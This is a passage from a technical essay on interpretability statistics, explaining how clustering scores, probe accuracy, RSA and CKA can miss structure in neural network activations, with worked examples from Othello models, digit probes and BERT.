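where ρ_A and ρ_B are the reliabilities of the two things being correlated. A hypothesis matrix contains no noise, so its reliability is 1. If the measured distances have a reliability of 0.70, even a perfect hypothesis can be expected to reach only √0.70, or 0.84.

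K-means also struggles with so few vectors per group because each vector pulls the centre of its own cluster towards itself. For example, 55 centred vectors might have unit length and be at right angles unless they share a category. A vector in a cluster with four unrelated vectors then has a squared distance of 0.8 to the centre. If another cluster of five already contains the other four members of its category, the squared distance to that centre is 1.2 − 1.12q, where q is the cosine between members. The vector therefore moves only if q is above 0.36. If the reliability is 0.24, it would stay in its original cluster even if all five members had the same true direction.

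A lucky starting position can still put some related vectors together, so an average ARI this close to zero counts against a strong grouping by category, though it is much less informative about a weak one.

Gangloff had more texts per concept (35 to 90). Comparing vectors from two halves of the texts gave a reliability of about 0.70 in the middle layers. The relations between concepts were nonetheless stable, with an RSA of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers. Individual concept vectors changed more, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90 between adjacent layers.

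These results are compatible because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change RSA. Gangloff fitted such a rotation on three quarters of the concepts, and it predicted the next layer's vectors for the remaining quarter better than assuming no change.

But Gangloff points out that every layer processed the same texts. If one concept's texts happen to mention graphs unusually often, its vector moves towards graphs at every layer, and this shared error raises the RSA. The 0.98 therefore shows that the measured relations persist through the network, not that they are accurate. Computing one layer's matrix from half of the texts and the other layer's from the rest would remove the shared error.

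### An imposed order for the days of the week

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, used a design better suited to a small set of vectors. They told language models that the days of the week now follow a scrambled order, then asked questions such as which day comes two steps after Monday. For each day, they averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over 36 questions that varied in wording and number of steps. They subtracted the mean of the seven averages from each, computed cosine distances between the results, and correlated these with the number of steps between days in the scrambled order, treated as a circle.

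In Gemma-31B, the average RSA over ten scrambles was 0.87 with the imposed order and −0.03 with the normal one. For Qwen-27B, the values were 0.67 and −0.01. The imposed order still had the higher RSA, by 0.52 in Gemma-31B and 0.41 in Qwen-27B, when the prompts only mentioned a day without asking about its position. The effect depends on the model, since in Qwen-9B the normal order had the higher RSA, at 0.44 against 0.10.

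The raw cosines gave little hint of this. Before centring, neighbours in the imposed order had an average cosine of 0.986 and neighbours in the normal order 0.979. A large shared component compresses cosines in just this way. If its squared length is s times that of each day's own component, and the two are at right angles, then

$$\cos_{\text{raw}}=\frac{s+\cos_{\text{centred}}}{s+1}$$

With s = 49, for instance, raw cosines of 0.986 and 0.979 correspond to centred ones of 0.30 and −0.05.

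With only seven days, ties limit how small the p-value can be. Rotating or reversing the circle doesn't change the distances between days, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orderings predict identical distances. In the scramble that David and Fomin checked, one more ordering scored equally well, which makes the lowest possible p-value there about 0.003. All ten scrambles in Gemma-31B still had p-values of 0.005 or less.

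K-means could not have tested this hypothesis, because seven points evenly spaced around a circle do not form groups. David and Fomin specified the distances they expected and averaged over 36 questions, which gave them a fairly stable point for each day. The harmfulness study had neither advantage, and Shah and colleagues reported no graded comparison between their vectors and the categories, so it remains open whether harms in the same category have more similar vectors than other harms do.

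### A test for the harmfulness categories

New vectors for the same 55 subcategories could answer the question. Each harmful prompt should be paired with a harmless one in similar wording, so that phrasing cancels out. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 20 such pairs per subcategory. After they removed the shared harm direction, the category vectors still carried harm-related information to different degrees, in a similar order across three models (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). They did not compare the subcategories with the categories.

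The analysis would split the prompts into two halves, build one vector per subcategory from each half, project out the shared direction and compute a distance matrix for each half. The correlation between the two matrices estimates their reliability. Each matrix can then be correlated with a 0-and-1 matrix that marks whether two subcategories belong to the same category, and a permutation test can assess that correlation by shuffling the subcategories among the categories.

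Such a test can detect quite weak structure. Suppose subcategories of the same category have an average cosine of 0.12, the others average 0, and individual cosines vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 0.12 is far below the 0.36 that k-means needed above, but the RSA would still be 0.30, while shuffled categories would mostly score within 0.05 of zero. Kendall's tau-a could be at most 0.14 because only 110 of the 1,485 pairs share a category, which creates many ties.

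Running k-means with 11 clusters on the same vectors would allow a direct comparison. If the RSA were clearly above chance and the ARI still zero, the categories would affect the distances without forming groups that k-means can find. Running the same RSA on word statistics would show whether shared vocabulary is enough to explain the result. If the two halves agreed well and the RSA stayed within a narrow band around zero, that would be good evidence that these vectors are not organised by CatQA's categories. If the halves disagreed, the researchers would need more prompts to learn much from either statistic.

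## What probe accuracy leaves out

Linear probes often find labels that k-means misses, but probe accuracy is also a partition statistic and can produce null results too. It ignores how far each item lies from the probe's boundary. When the label comes from cutting a quantity into two classes, accuracy also ignores differences within each class. With roughly normal data, each of these losses is like discarding about a third of the sample, which is too little to hide a strong effect. A probe can miss much more if it is trained to predict the wrong variable, or the right variable in the wrong form.

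### Counting right answers

An item's margin is its distance from the probe's boundary, positive if the item is on the correct side and negative if it isn't. Suppose the margins of n test items are normally distributed with a mean of δ and a standard deviation of 1. The average margin has a standard error of 1/√n, so it is typically δ√n standard errors above zero.

Accuracy is the share of positive margins. This share is Φ(δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and for small δ

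$$\Phi(\delta)\approx\frac12+\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

At chance, accuracy has a standard error of 1/(2√n). Dividing the gain over ½ by this standard error gives √(2/π) × δ√n, or about 0.80 δ√n. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so counting right answers is like discarding 1 − 2/π, or about 36%, of the test items.

The loss is larger when accuracy is close to 100%, because there are few errors left to count. If a researcher wants to estimate δ itself, for example to compare two layers, counting effectively retains this share of a large sample:

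$$\frac{(1+\delta^2/2)\,\varphi(\delta)^2}{\Phi(\delta)\,\big(1-\Phi(\delta)\big)}$$

where φ is the normal density. The share is 66% at an accuracy of 84%, 39% at 98% and only 8% at 99.9%.

*Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) used simulations and four brain-imaging datasets to compare measures of how different two activity patterns are. Continuous distances were substantially more reliable than classification accuracy, partly because accuracy only counts correct classifications and partly because all the patterns shifted between one scanning run and the next.

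Such shifts could also affect a probe trained on one kind of text and tested on another. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and +1, and every test item moves up by 1. Accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, although the classes are as far apart as before. The average margin does not change, because one class's margin rises by as much as the other's falls. *Default mode network activation at task switches reflects mental task-set structure* scores its classifiers by average margin instead of accuracy, partly because the margin has no upper limit.

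The size of a margin depends on the scale of the activations, and a few extreme items can dominate the average, so it makes sense to divide by the standard deviation and to report accuracy as well.

### Splitting a quantity in two

Researchers also lose information when they turn a quantity into a label before training the probe, for instance by calling the top half of a set of toxicity ratings "toxic". Let x be the rating and y some measure from the activations, both normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. If s is +1 for ratings above the median and −1 for the rest, then

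$$\mathrm{corr}(s,y)=r\,E|x|=r\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,r$$

The constant is the same as before because a right answer is also a quantity cut in two, namely the margin cut at zero.

MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, simulate 50 observations from a population with a correlation of 0.40. The sample correlation was 0.30 (p = 0.03). It fell to 0.21 (p = 0.15) after a median split of one variable, and to 0.06 (p = 0.78) after both were split. The last drop was partly due to chance, since splitting both variables turns a population correlation of r into (2/π) arcsin r, which is 0.26 here. Splitting one variable lowers the chance of detecting the effect from 84% to 63%, the same as using only 32 of the 50 observations.

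Splitting the ratings away from the median reduces the correlation more than a median split does. If the label covers only the top 10% of ratings, the correlation falls to 0.58 of its original value, and the squared correlation to about a third.

These losses can turn a borderline result into a null result, but they rarely explain a null result in a large study. With 1,000 items, a correlation of 0.2 between a probe's predictions and the true ratings is 6.3 standard deviations above the average for shuffled ratings. Splitting the ratings lowers this distance to 5.0, and splitting the predictions too, which amounts to counting right answers, lowers it to 4.1. The accuracy would be 56%, clearly above chance. The ARI of the same two splits would be about 0.02, mostly because the ARI squares the agreement.

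In small samples, a split can also raise a correlation by chance, so a better score after splitting is not a good reason to split. With a true correlation of 0.10 and 50 observations, splitting raised the correlation in 41% of MacCallum and colleagues' 10,000 simulated samples.

Splitting can also create false effects. In another example from MacCallum and colleagues, an outcome has a correlation of 0.70 with one predictor and 0.35 with a second, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. A regression correctly gives the second predictor a weight of zero. After median splits of both predictors, the second appears to have an effect of its own (p = 0.02). The same could happen if a researcher tests whether a model represents politeness apart from text length, and controls for length by sorting the texts into short and long, because polite texts might still be longer than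 others within each group.

### Asking an Othello network about the wrong colours

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip any opposing discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million random games. The training data contained only the names of squares, with no description of the rules or the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

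Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% in every layer, compared with 27% to 29% when trained on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer, which can compute nonlinear functions of the activations, had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that any internal representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

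Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, their linear probes distinguished the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"):

| Probe | Accuracy, first layer tested | Accuracy, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
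| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels differ only by whose turn it is. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 otherwise, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then c = mt. Suppose the activations contain m and t in separate directions, so that a linear probe can compute any sum am + bt. If m and t are independent and each is equally often +1 and −1, the covariance of this sum with the colour is

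$$E\big[mt\,(am+bt)\big]=a\,E[t]+b\,E[m]=0$$

No linear probe could then predict the colour better than chance, even though two values that linear probes can decode determine it exactly. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by multiplying those values.

This gives a rough prediction of the linear probe's accuracy. About 53% of the squares are empty on average. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest would be right 53% + 47%/2, or 76.5%, of the time, close to the measured 75%. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy, even partway through the first layer.

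A graded statistic would not have helped, because an RSA with a matrix for black and white would also be zero in the same idealised case. Squared distances between activations depend on whether two positions match in m and whether they match in t, and neither is correlated with whether they match in colour.

Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses the directions they had found by pushing the activations towards "mine" or "yours" for one square and comparing the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method, which relies on nonlinear probes, gave 0.12 errors.

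The board explains only part of the network's behaviour. From about move 30, the network often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. It may use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board directions still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average.

Nanda and colleagues also found that linear probes could detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. The earlier probes had not tested for this variable. The result for "mine" and "yours" does not seem to depend on a large network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that first-layer probes were about equally accurate in networks with one, four and eight layers.

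### Reading numbers from circles

When a regression probe predicts numbers, a high R² can be misleading. The whole numbers from 0 to 999 have a variance of 83,333, but their last digits have a variance of only 8.25. A readout that gets the first two digits right and carries no information about the last can therefore reach an R² of 0.9999.

Exact accuracy is much harder to achieve than a high R². A regression with an R² of 0.99 has a typical error of about 29, so if its errors are roughly normal, rounding its predictions gives the correct number only about 1.4% of the time. Levy and Geva (2024) note in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that the predictions of linear probes in earlier work correlated highly with the true numbers but were rarely exact.

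Levy and Geva suspected that language models represent the digits separately, because the models' mistakes looked like misread digits. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit, with a circle as its target. In base b, the digit t corresponds to the point

$$\big(\cos(2\pi t/b),\ \sin(2\pi t/b)\big)$$

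In base 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. The digit 7 lies at 252 degrees, or (−0.31, −0.95). The probe maps the activations linearly to a point with two coordinates. Dividing the point's angle by 36 degrees and rounding gives the digit. The answer is right if the angle is off by less than 18 degrees, however large the full number is.

The probes were trained on 1,800 numbers and tested on 200 others. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, they recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed the whole number on a single circle, with one position for each of 2,000 values, was right less than 1% of the time. In most other bases, accuracy was below 20%. These low scores are a useful control because the probes had the same form and used the same data. If circular probes worked well on any vectors, base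 9 should have done about as well as base 10.

The circle can also be tested by changing the activations. Reversing the signs of both coordinates moves a digit halfway round, so 7 becomes 2, and doing this to the tens digit of 375 should give 325. Levy and Geva made this change in an early layer of Llama on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. A comparable change based on a linear probe succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the model does seem to use the circles, but since the change worked at most 15% of the time, the model probably also gets information about the number from elsewhere.

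Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the vectors that models assign to number tokens before the first layer. Each model has only one such vector per number, so an ordinary classifier cannot learn a number that is missing from its training set. Their probe avoids this problem by describing every number with sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Slow waves give a number's rough size, and fast waves distinguish it from its neighbours, somewhat like the hour and minute hands of a clock. The probe learns how these waves relate to the vectors, so it can identify numbers it has not seen.

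The experiments covered models from three families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The wave-based probe recovered nearly all the numbers in almost every model and consistently outperformed regressions on the number or its logarithm. Its accuracy was 0 on random vectors and on the real vectors shuffled among the numbers.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, on which the wave-based probe did poorly even though the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. A researcher who treated this probe as definitive would have concluded that OLMo 2 32B lacks precise representations of numbers, just as others might have from the linear probes. The model more likely represents numbers precisely in some other form.

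The probe's errors in the other models can be informative. In Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the vectors for these four numbers to fit the wave pattern, and the model's error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

Later layers show a similar pattern in ordinary text. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) probed every layer of six models on sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. Its wave-based probes recovered unseen numbers with more than 90% accuracy in most cases, and most of the accuracies below 80% were in the first and last layers.

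They also compared their probe with TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates a middle layer's activations into predictions of the model's output. Long numbers take up several tokens, so they tested how much information the activations at the last token contain about the earlier ones. In a small Llama model, the wave-based probe recovered the preceding part of the number with 99% accuracy. TunedLens could recover number tokens from at most two positions back, with 50% accuracy. Someone using only TunedLens would have concluded that the model carries numbers forward less well than other words.

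A probe's training data can matter as much as its form. Štefánik and colleagues found that probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts did well on those prompts but not on ordinary text, while probes trained on ordinary text worked on both. A null result on new text can therefore mean that the probe learned something specific to its training prompts.

A probe's own design can also cause errors. The wave-based probe identified 6 of the 7 days of the week and 11 of the 12 months in every model, trained each time on the remaining days or months. All its errors were on Monday and January, the first items of each list. When Štefánik and colleagues reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. The failures therefore came from how the probe handles the number zero, not from how the models represent Monday.

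### What a probe can compute

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply a measure that makes the dependence on the probe explicit. Let V be the set of functions that a probe may compute. The usable information in activations Z about a label Y is

$$I_V(Z\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid Z)$$

The first H is the lowest average prediction loss that any function in V can reach without the activations, and the second is the lowest that any can reach with them. For the colour of an Othello disc, the usable information is small if V contains only linear functions and large if V also contains networks with a hidden layer. For whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", it is large in both cases.

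A null result from a probe therefore applies only to the functions that probe can represent. Researchers can try more flexible probes until one succeeds, but a flexible probe may compute much of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. They use several controls to check for this.

The simplest control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. In the Othello study by Li and colleagues, linear probes for black and white reached 71% to 73% accuracy on a random network and at most 80% on the trained one, so most of that 80% was not evidence of learning. Nonlinear probes improved from about 75% on the random network to 98% on the trained one. The random baseline also needs checking. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for theirs, which is too low to be a useful comparison because a probe that always answered "empty" would get 53%.

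Another control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, replaces the real labels with random ones. For parts of speech, it gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. If the probe learns them as well as the real tags, its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that the network organises words by part of speech.

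### Measuring effort with description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score, called description length, that measures both how well a trained probe predicts the labels and how hard it is for the probe to learn them. If Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits Alice needs to transmit all the labels to Bob.

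A good probe makes the message shorter. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.97 bits for a probability of 0.51 and 0.01 bits for a probability of 0.99, so description length captures differences in confidence that accuracy doesn't. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

One solution, the online code, is to send the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on it, use that probe to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. With K labels and blocks that end at items t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n, the total length is

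$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where θᵢ stands for the probe trained on the first tᵢ items. The other solution, the variational code, adds the cost of sending the probe's weights, which is low when only a few weights need to be precise.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 items with two equally common labels. A probe that is right 90% of the time, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, needs 0.47 bits per label. If the probe stays at chance for the first 100 items and then reaches this level, the online code takes 100 + 900 × 0.47, or about 522 bits. If it stays at chance for the first 500 items and then reaches the same 90% accuracy, the code takes about 734 bits.

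Voita and Titov used the older language model ELMo and about 950,000 labelled words. They compared real part-of-speech tags with random tags of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, and measured the length of the variational code in thousands of bits:

| | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
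| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

In layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. Vectors in this layer do not depend on context, so a probe can memorise one tag per word but cannot distinguish "run" as a noun from "run" as a verb. Memorising the random tags was harder, however. Their code was 64% longer, and after unneeded neurons were removed, the probe's two hidden layers kept 214 and 137 neurons, compared with 33 and 49 for the real tags.

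Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the wrong set of tags in eight of them, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 also changed with the random starting weights, but description length was always shorter for layer 1.

They also compared ELMo with a version that had random weights above layer 0. On a separate part-of-speech dataset, probe accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, a difference that is easy to dismiss. The online code took 192,000 bits for the trained model and 294,000 for the random one.

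The method remains in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Code lengths can be compared only when the labels and items are the same, because more items or more varied labels need more bits regardless of what the network represents.

Description length also cannot correct a badly chosen variable. If a linear probe predicts the colour of an Othello disc no better than chance, encoding each disc's colour takes about one bit, however many games the probe trains on. With "mine" and "yours" as the labels, the same kind of probe could encode nearly all the discs' labels in a small fraction of a bit each.

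## When similarity measures miss what groups or probes find

RSA and CKA avoid some of the problems with probes because they don't require training a readout or splitting a quantity into two classes. But both can give a low score to a label that a linear probe decodes perfectly, because directions with little variance contribute little to the score. Linear CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance, so a direction with nine times the variance of another counts 81 times as much.

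### A perfectly readable label with a CKA of 0.11

Suppose a layer has two neurons and no noise. A label with two equally common values sets the first neuron to −1 or +1, and an unrelated factor, such as the topic of the text, sets the second to −3 or +3. The neurons' variances are 1 and 9, so the label accounts for 10% of the total variance.

A probe that checks the sign of the first neuron gets every label right, and a regression has an R² of 1. K-means with four clusters also works, because it finds the four combinations of label and topic and no cluster mixes the two labels. Now let λᵢ be the variance along principal component i, and let the label lie entirely on component k. The CKA between the activations X and the label y is

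$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,y)=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{82}}\approx0.11$$

RSA gives the same 0.11 if it correlates squared distances with a label matrix of 0s and 1s. A permutation test would still detect the label, since with 200 items the average CKA for shuffled labels is only about 0.006. But the 0.11 could be misread as a small amount of structure on a scale from 0 to 1.

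A permutation test is less help when a researcher compares two representations. Delete the first neuron, and the best possible probe drops from 100% to 50%. The CKA between the original activations and the damaged copy X′ is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,X')=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}=\sqrt{\frac{81}{82}}\approx0.994$$

This value depends on how the other 90% of the variance is spread. If the activations had ten directions with 10% each, deleting one would give a CKA of 0.949. If the other 90% were spread over 90 directions with 1% each, deleting the 10% direction would give a CKA of 0.69, and the damage would be obvious. CKA stays high after a label is lost mainly when a few other directions hold most of the variance.

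Orthogonal Procrustes, another way to compare representations, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. It weights directions by their variance rather than by the square of their variance. Expressed as a similarity between 0 and 1, it gives √0.9, or about 0.949, for the damaged copy, regardless of how the remaining variance is spread across directions.

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, tested such measures by adjusting random noise step by step to make it more similar to electrode recordings from five experiments on monkeys. As the noise changed, they checked how well a classifier could read the task variables from it. In one dataset, the noise reached a CKA near 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. With a simplified target that had only two components,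 the noise matched the smaller one only at very high values of CKA, but much earlier when they optimized Procrustes similarity.

They also looked for the similarity score at which the classifier recovered 90% of the task information. For a single dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. For Procrustes similarity, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and above 0.8 in another. So there is no general threshold above which a similarity score guarantees that two representations carry the same information.

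### An average over every possible readout

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain the problem in terms of probes. Choose a target z, with one number for each item. The best linear readout of z from X, with a penalty on large weights, is XXᵀz up to a constant. The best readout from Y is YYᵀz. To see how far the two readouts agree, multiply their outputs item by item and add up the products. If z is random, with values that have unit variance and are uncorrelated across items, the average agreement is

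$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\top}XX^{\top}YY^{\top}z\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}\big)=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$$

which is the numerator of linear CKA. The denominator only rescales it. CKA is therefore the average agreement between readouts over all possible targets, and the label that a researcher cares about is just one of these targets.

In the two-neuron example, deleting the first neuron leaves the readout for topic unchanged and reduces the readout for the label to zero. The average barely changes because the readout for topic is much larger. The penalty keeps the weights small, so a readout is larger when the direction it uses has more variance.

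If the penalty applies to the size of the readout's output instead of its weights, the result is a score based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which pairs up directions in the two representations so that each pair correlates as strongly as possible. This score counts every direction equally and averages over them, so in a layer with 1,000 directions, deleting the one that carries the label lowers the mean squared correlation only from 1 to 0.999.

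Harvey and colleagues also define a best case and a worst case over targets. The worst case is of limited use because there are always targets that neither representation can predict, and agreement on those targets is zero. Fixing the target in advance is more promising, but they leave this for future work. With the label as the target, the agreement between the original and the damaged copy is exactly zero.

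### Hard features take up little variance

Ordinary training can produce the same imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new inputs. Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained only around 5%. If that 5% lay on a separate principal component, deleting that component would leave the CKA at 0.995 or higher.

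The network uses the hard feature despite its small share. When Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's outputs for that feature flipped, while its outputs for the easy one stayed the same. But when they kept only the top two principal components, accuracy was perfect on the easy feature and at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four components.

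Measured by RSA, networks that had learned both features were very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one, and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature were not especially similar to each other. In some comparisons, two networks that computed the same hard features were less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distances gave much the same pattern. A low RSA score between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they compute different things.

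The gap in variance between easy and hard features seems to have two main causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned early tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on through different intermediate steps, and each leaves a different pattern in the activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its inputs.

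The bias towards easy features is not universal. In ResNet image classifiers, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. With one common training algorithm, switching off random neurons during training produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. So it isn't safe to assume that low-scoring features are hard or that hard features will score low.

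### BERT with most of its components deleted

An older experiment shows how much damage CKA can miss in a real language model. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest. They trained linear probes on the result to predict the sentiment of movie reviews, and also compared it with the original layer.

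A distance counted as large if it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points. The table shows how many components had to be deleted before each distance exceeded this baseline. Probe accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance is 50%.

| | Components deleted | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
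| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

BERT's layers have 768 neurons, so only about 23 components were left when the CKA distance passed the baseline, which is the distance between two random starting points. CKA did change before that, but a researcher who treats differences smaller than the baseline as unimportant would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the directions a representation uses most, looks best in the table but has the opposite weakness of reacting too strongly to random initialization. It put the seventh layers of two differently initialized BERT models further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. A measure this sensitive will also react to many differences that hardly affect what a probe can read. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes did consistently well across their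 tests, but in one set of models, no measure did better than chance at predicting how accuracy would change on unfamiliar data.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, evaluated 24 similarity measures on six tests, using networks for text, images and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite each other). No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

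One of the tests checks whether a measure can detect which features a network relies on. Klabunde and colleagues added artificial cues to the training data that gave away the correct label more often for some groups of models than for others. A good measure should rate models from the same group as more similar than models from different groups. They scored how well each measure separated the groups, from 0 to 1 (perfect). For BERT models trained on movie reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and RSA 0.47. The best measures, which compare each item's nearest neighbours in the two networks, scored 0.64. But for one image classifier, both CKA and RSA scored 1.00.

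CKA was the best measure for language overall, but it did poorly at separating BERT models that had learned different shortcuts. Except in a test that compared layers, the benchmark used only the last layer of each network, so the rankings might differ for other layers.

### Typical and untypical birds

All these cases compare representations with each other or with features the researchers chose for the purpose. *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which compared ways of pooling a word's tokens, is mainly about human categories. It reports high scores for groups but low scores for degrees of membership in over 40 language models.

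*From Tokens to Thoughts* used data from 1970s psychology experiments in which people rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper used k-means to cluster the items by their activations, and the clusters matched the human categories with an AMI of about 0.55 at each model's best layer. It then ranked the items by their cosine similarity to the name of their category, such as *robin* to *bird*. For most models, the correlation between this ranking and the human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The paper interprets these results to mean that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss the structure inside them.

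That may be true, but the two results come from different layers. The AMI of 0.55 is from the best layer, while the headline correlations are from static embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. The main text gives an average AMI of about 0.45 for these embeddings, but an appendix that lists scores by model and dataset has no AMI above 0.29. Llama 3 8B has AMIs between 0.02 and 0.04 and an ARI below 0.01. The same table has negative values for unadjusted mutual information, which is impossible, so some columns may be mislabelled. If the appendix is right, the static embeddings of many models contain neither clear categories nor much typicality, and the contrast between the two largely disappears there.

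Fortunately, the paper also gives the correlations for the layer with the highest AMI. These are the values for the largest dataset, with 552 items:

| | Static embeddings | Layer with the highest AMI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.161 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.099 | 0.138 |
| Phi 2 | 0.044 | 0.142 |
| BERT-large | 0.275 | 0.148 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, text part | 0.315 | 0.055 |

The correlations at the best layer are also weak, which supports the paper's interpretation better than the headline comparison does. But the paper also describes them as systematically weaker than those from static embeddings, and the reported values give little support for this. Excluding two older methods that have only one layer, 30 models have both values for this dataset. The correlation at the best layer was higher than the static one for 13 of them, lower for 15 and the same for two. The paper reports no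 correlations for other layers, so typicality could be stronger at a layer in between.

Many of these correlations are statistically significant, so they are not null results in that sense. With 552 items, a correlation is significant if it exceeds about 0.08, and Llama 3 70B's is 0.161. The smallest dataset has only 48 items, which raises the threshold to about 0.28, and a test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 almost three times out of four.

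### The ratings, the layer or the similarity score

Noise in the human ratings cannot explain much of the weak correlations. Noise would reduce a true correlation of 0.40 to 0.15 only if the ratings' reliability were as low as 0.14, and then even a perfect model could not be expected to score above √0.14, or 0.37. But Word2Vec, a much older method that gives every word one fixed vector, reached 0.437 on a dataset where Llama 3 70B reached 0.155. Since both used the same ratings, the difference must come from the vectors or from how similarity was computed.

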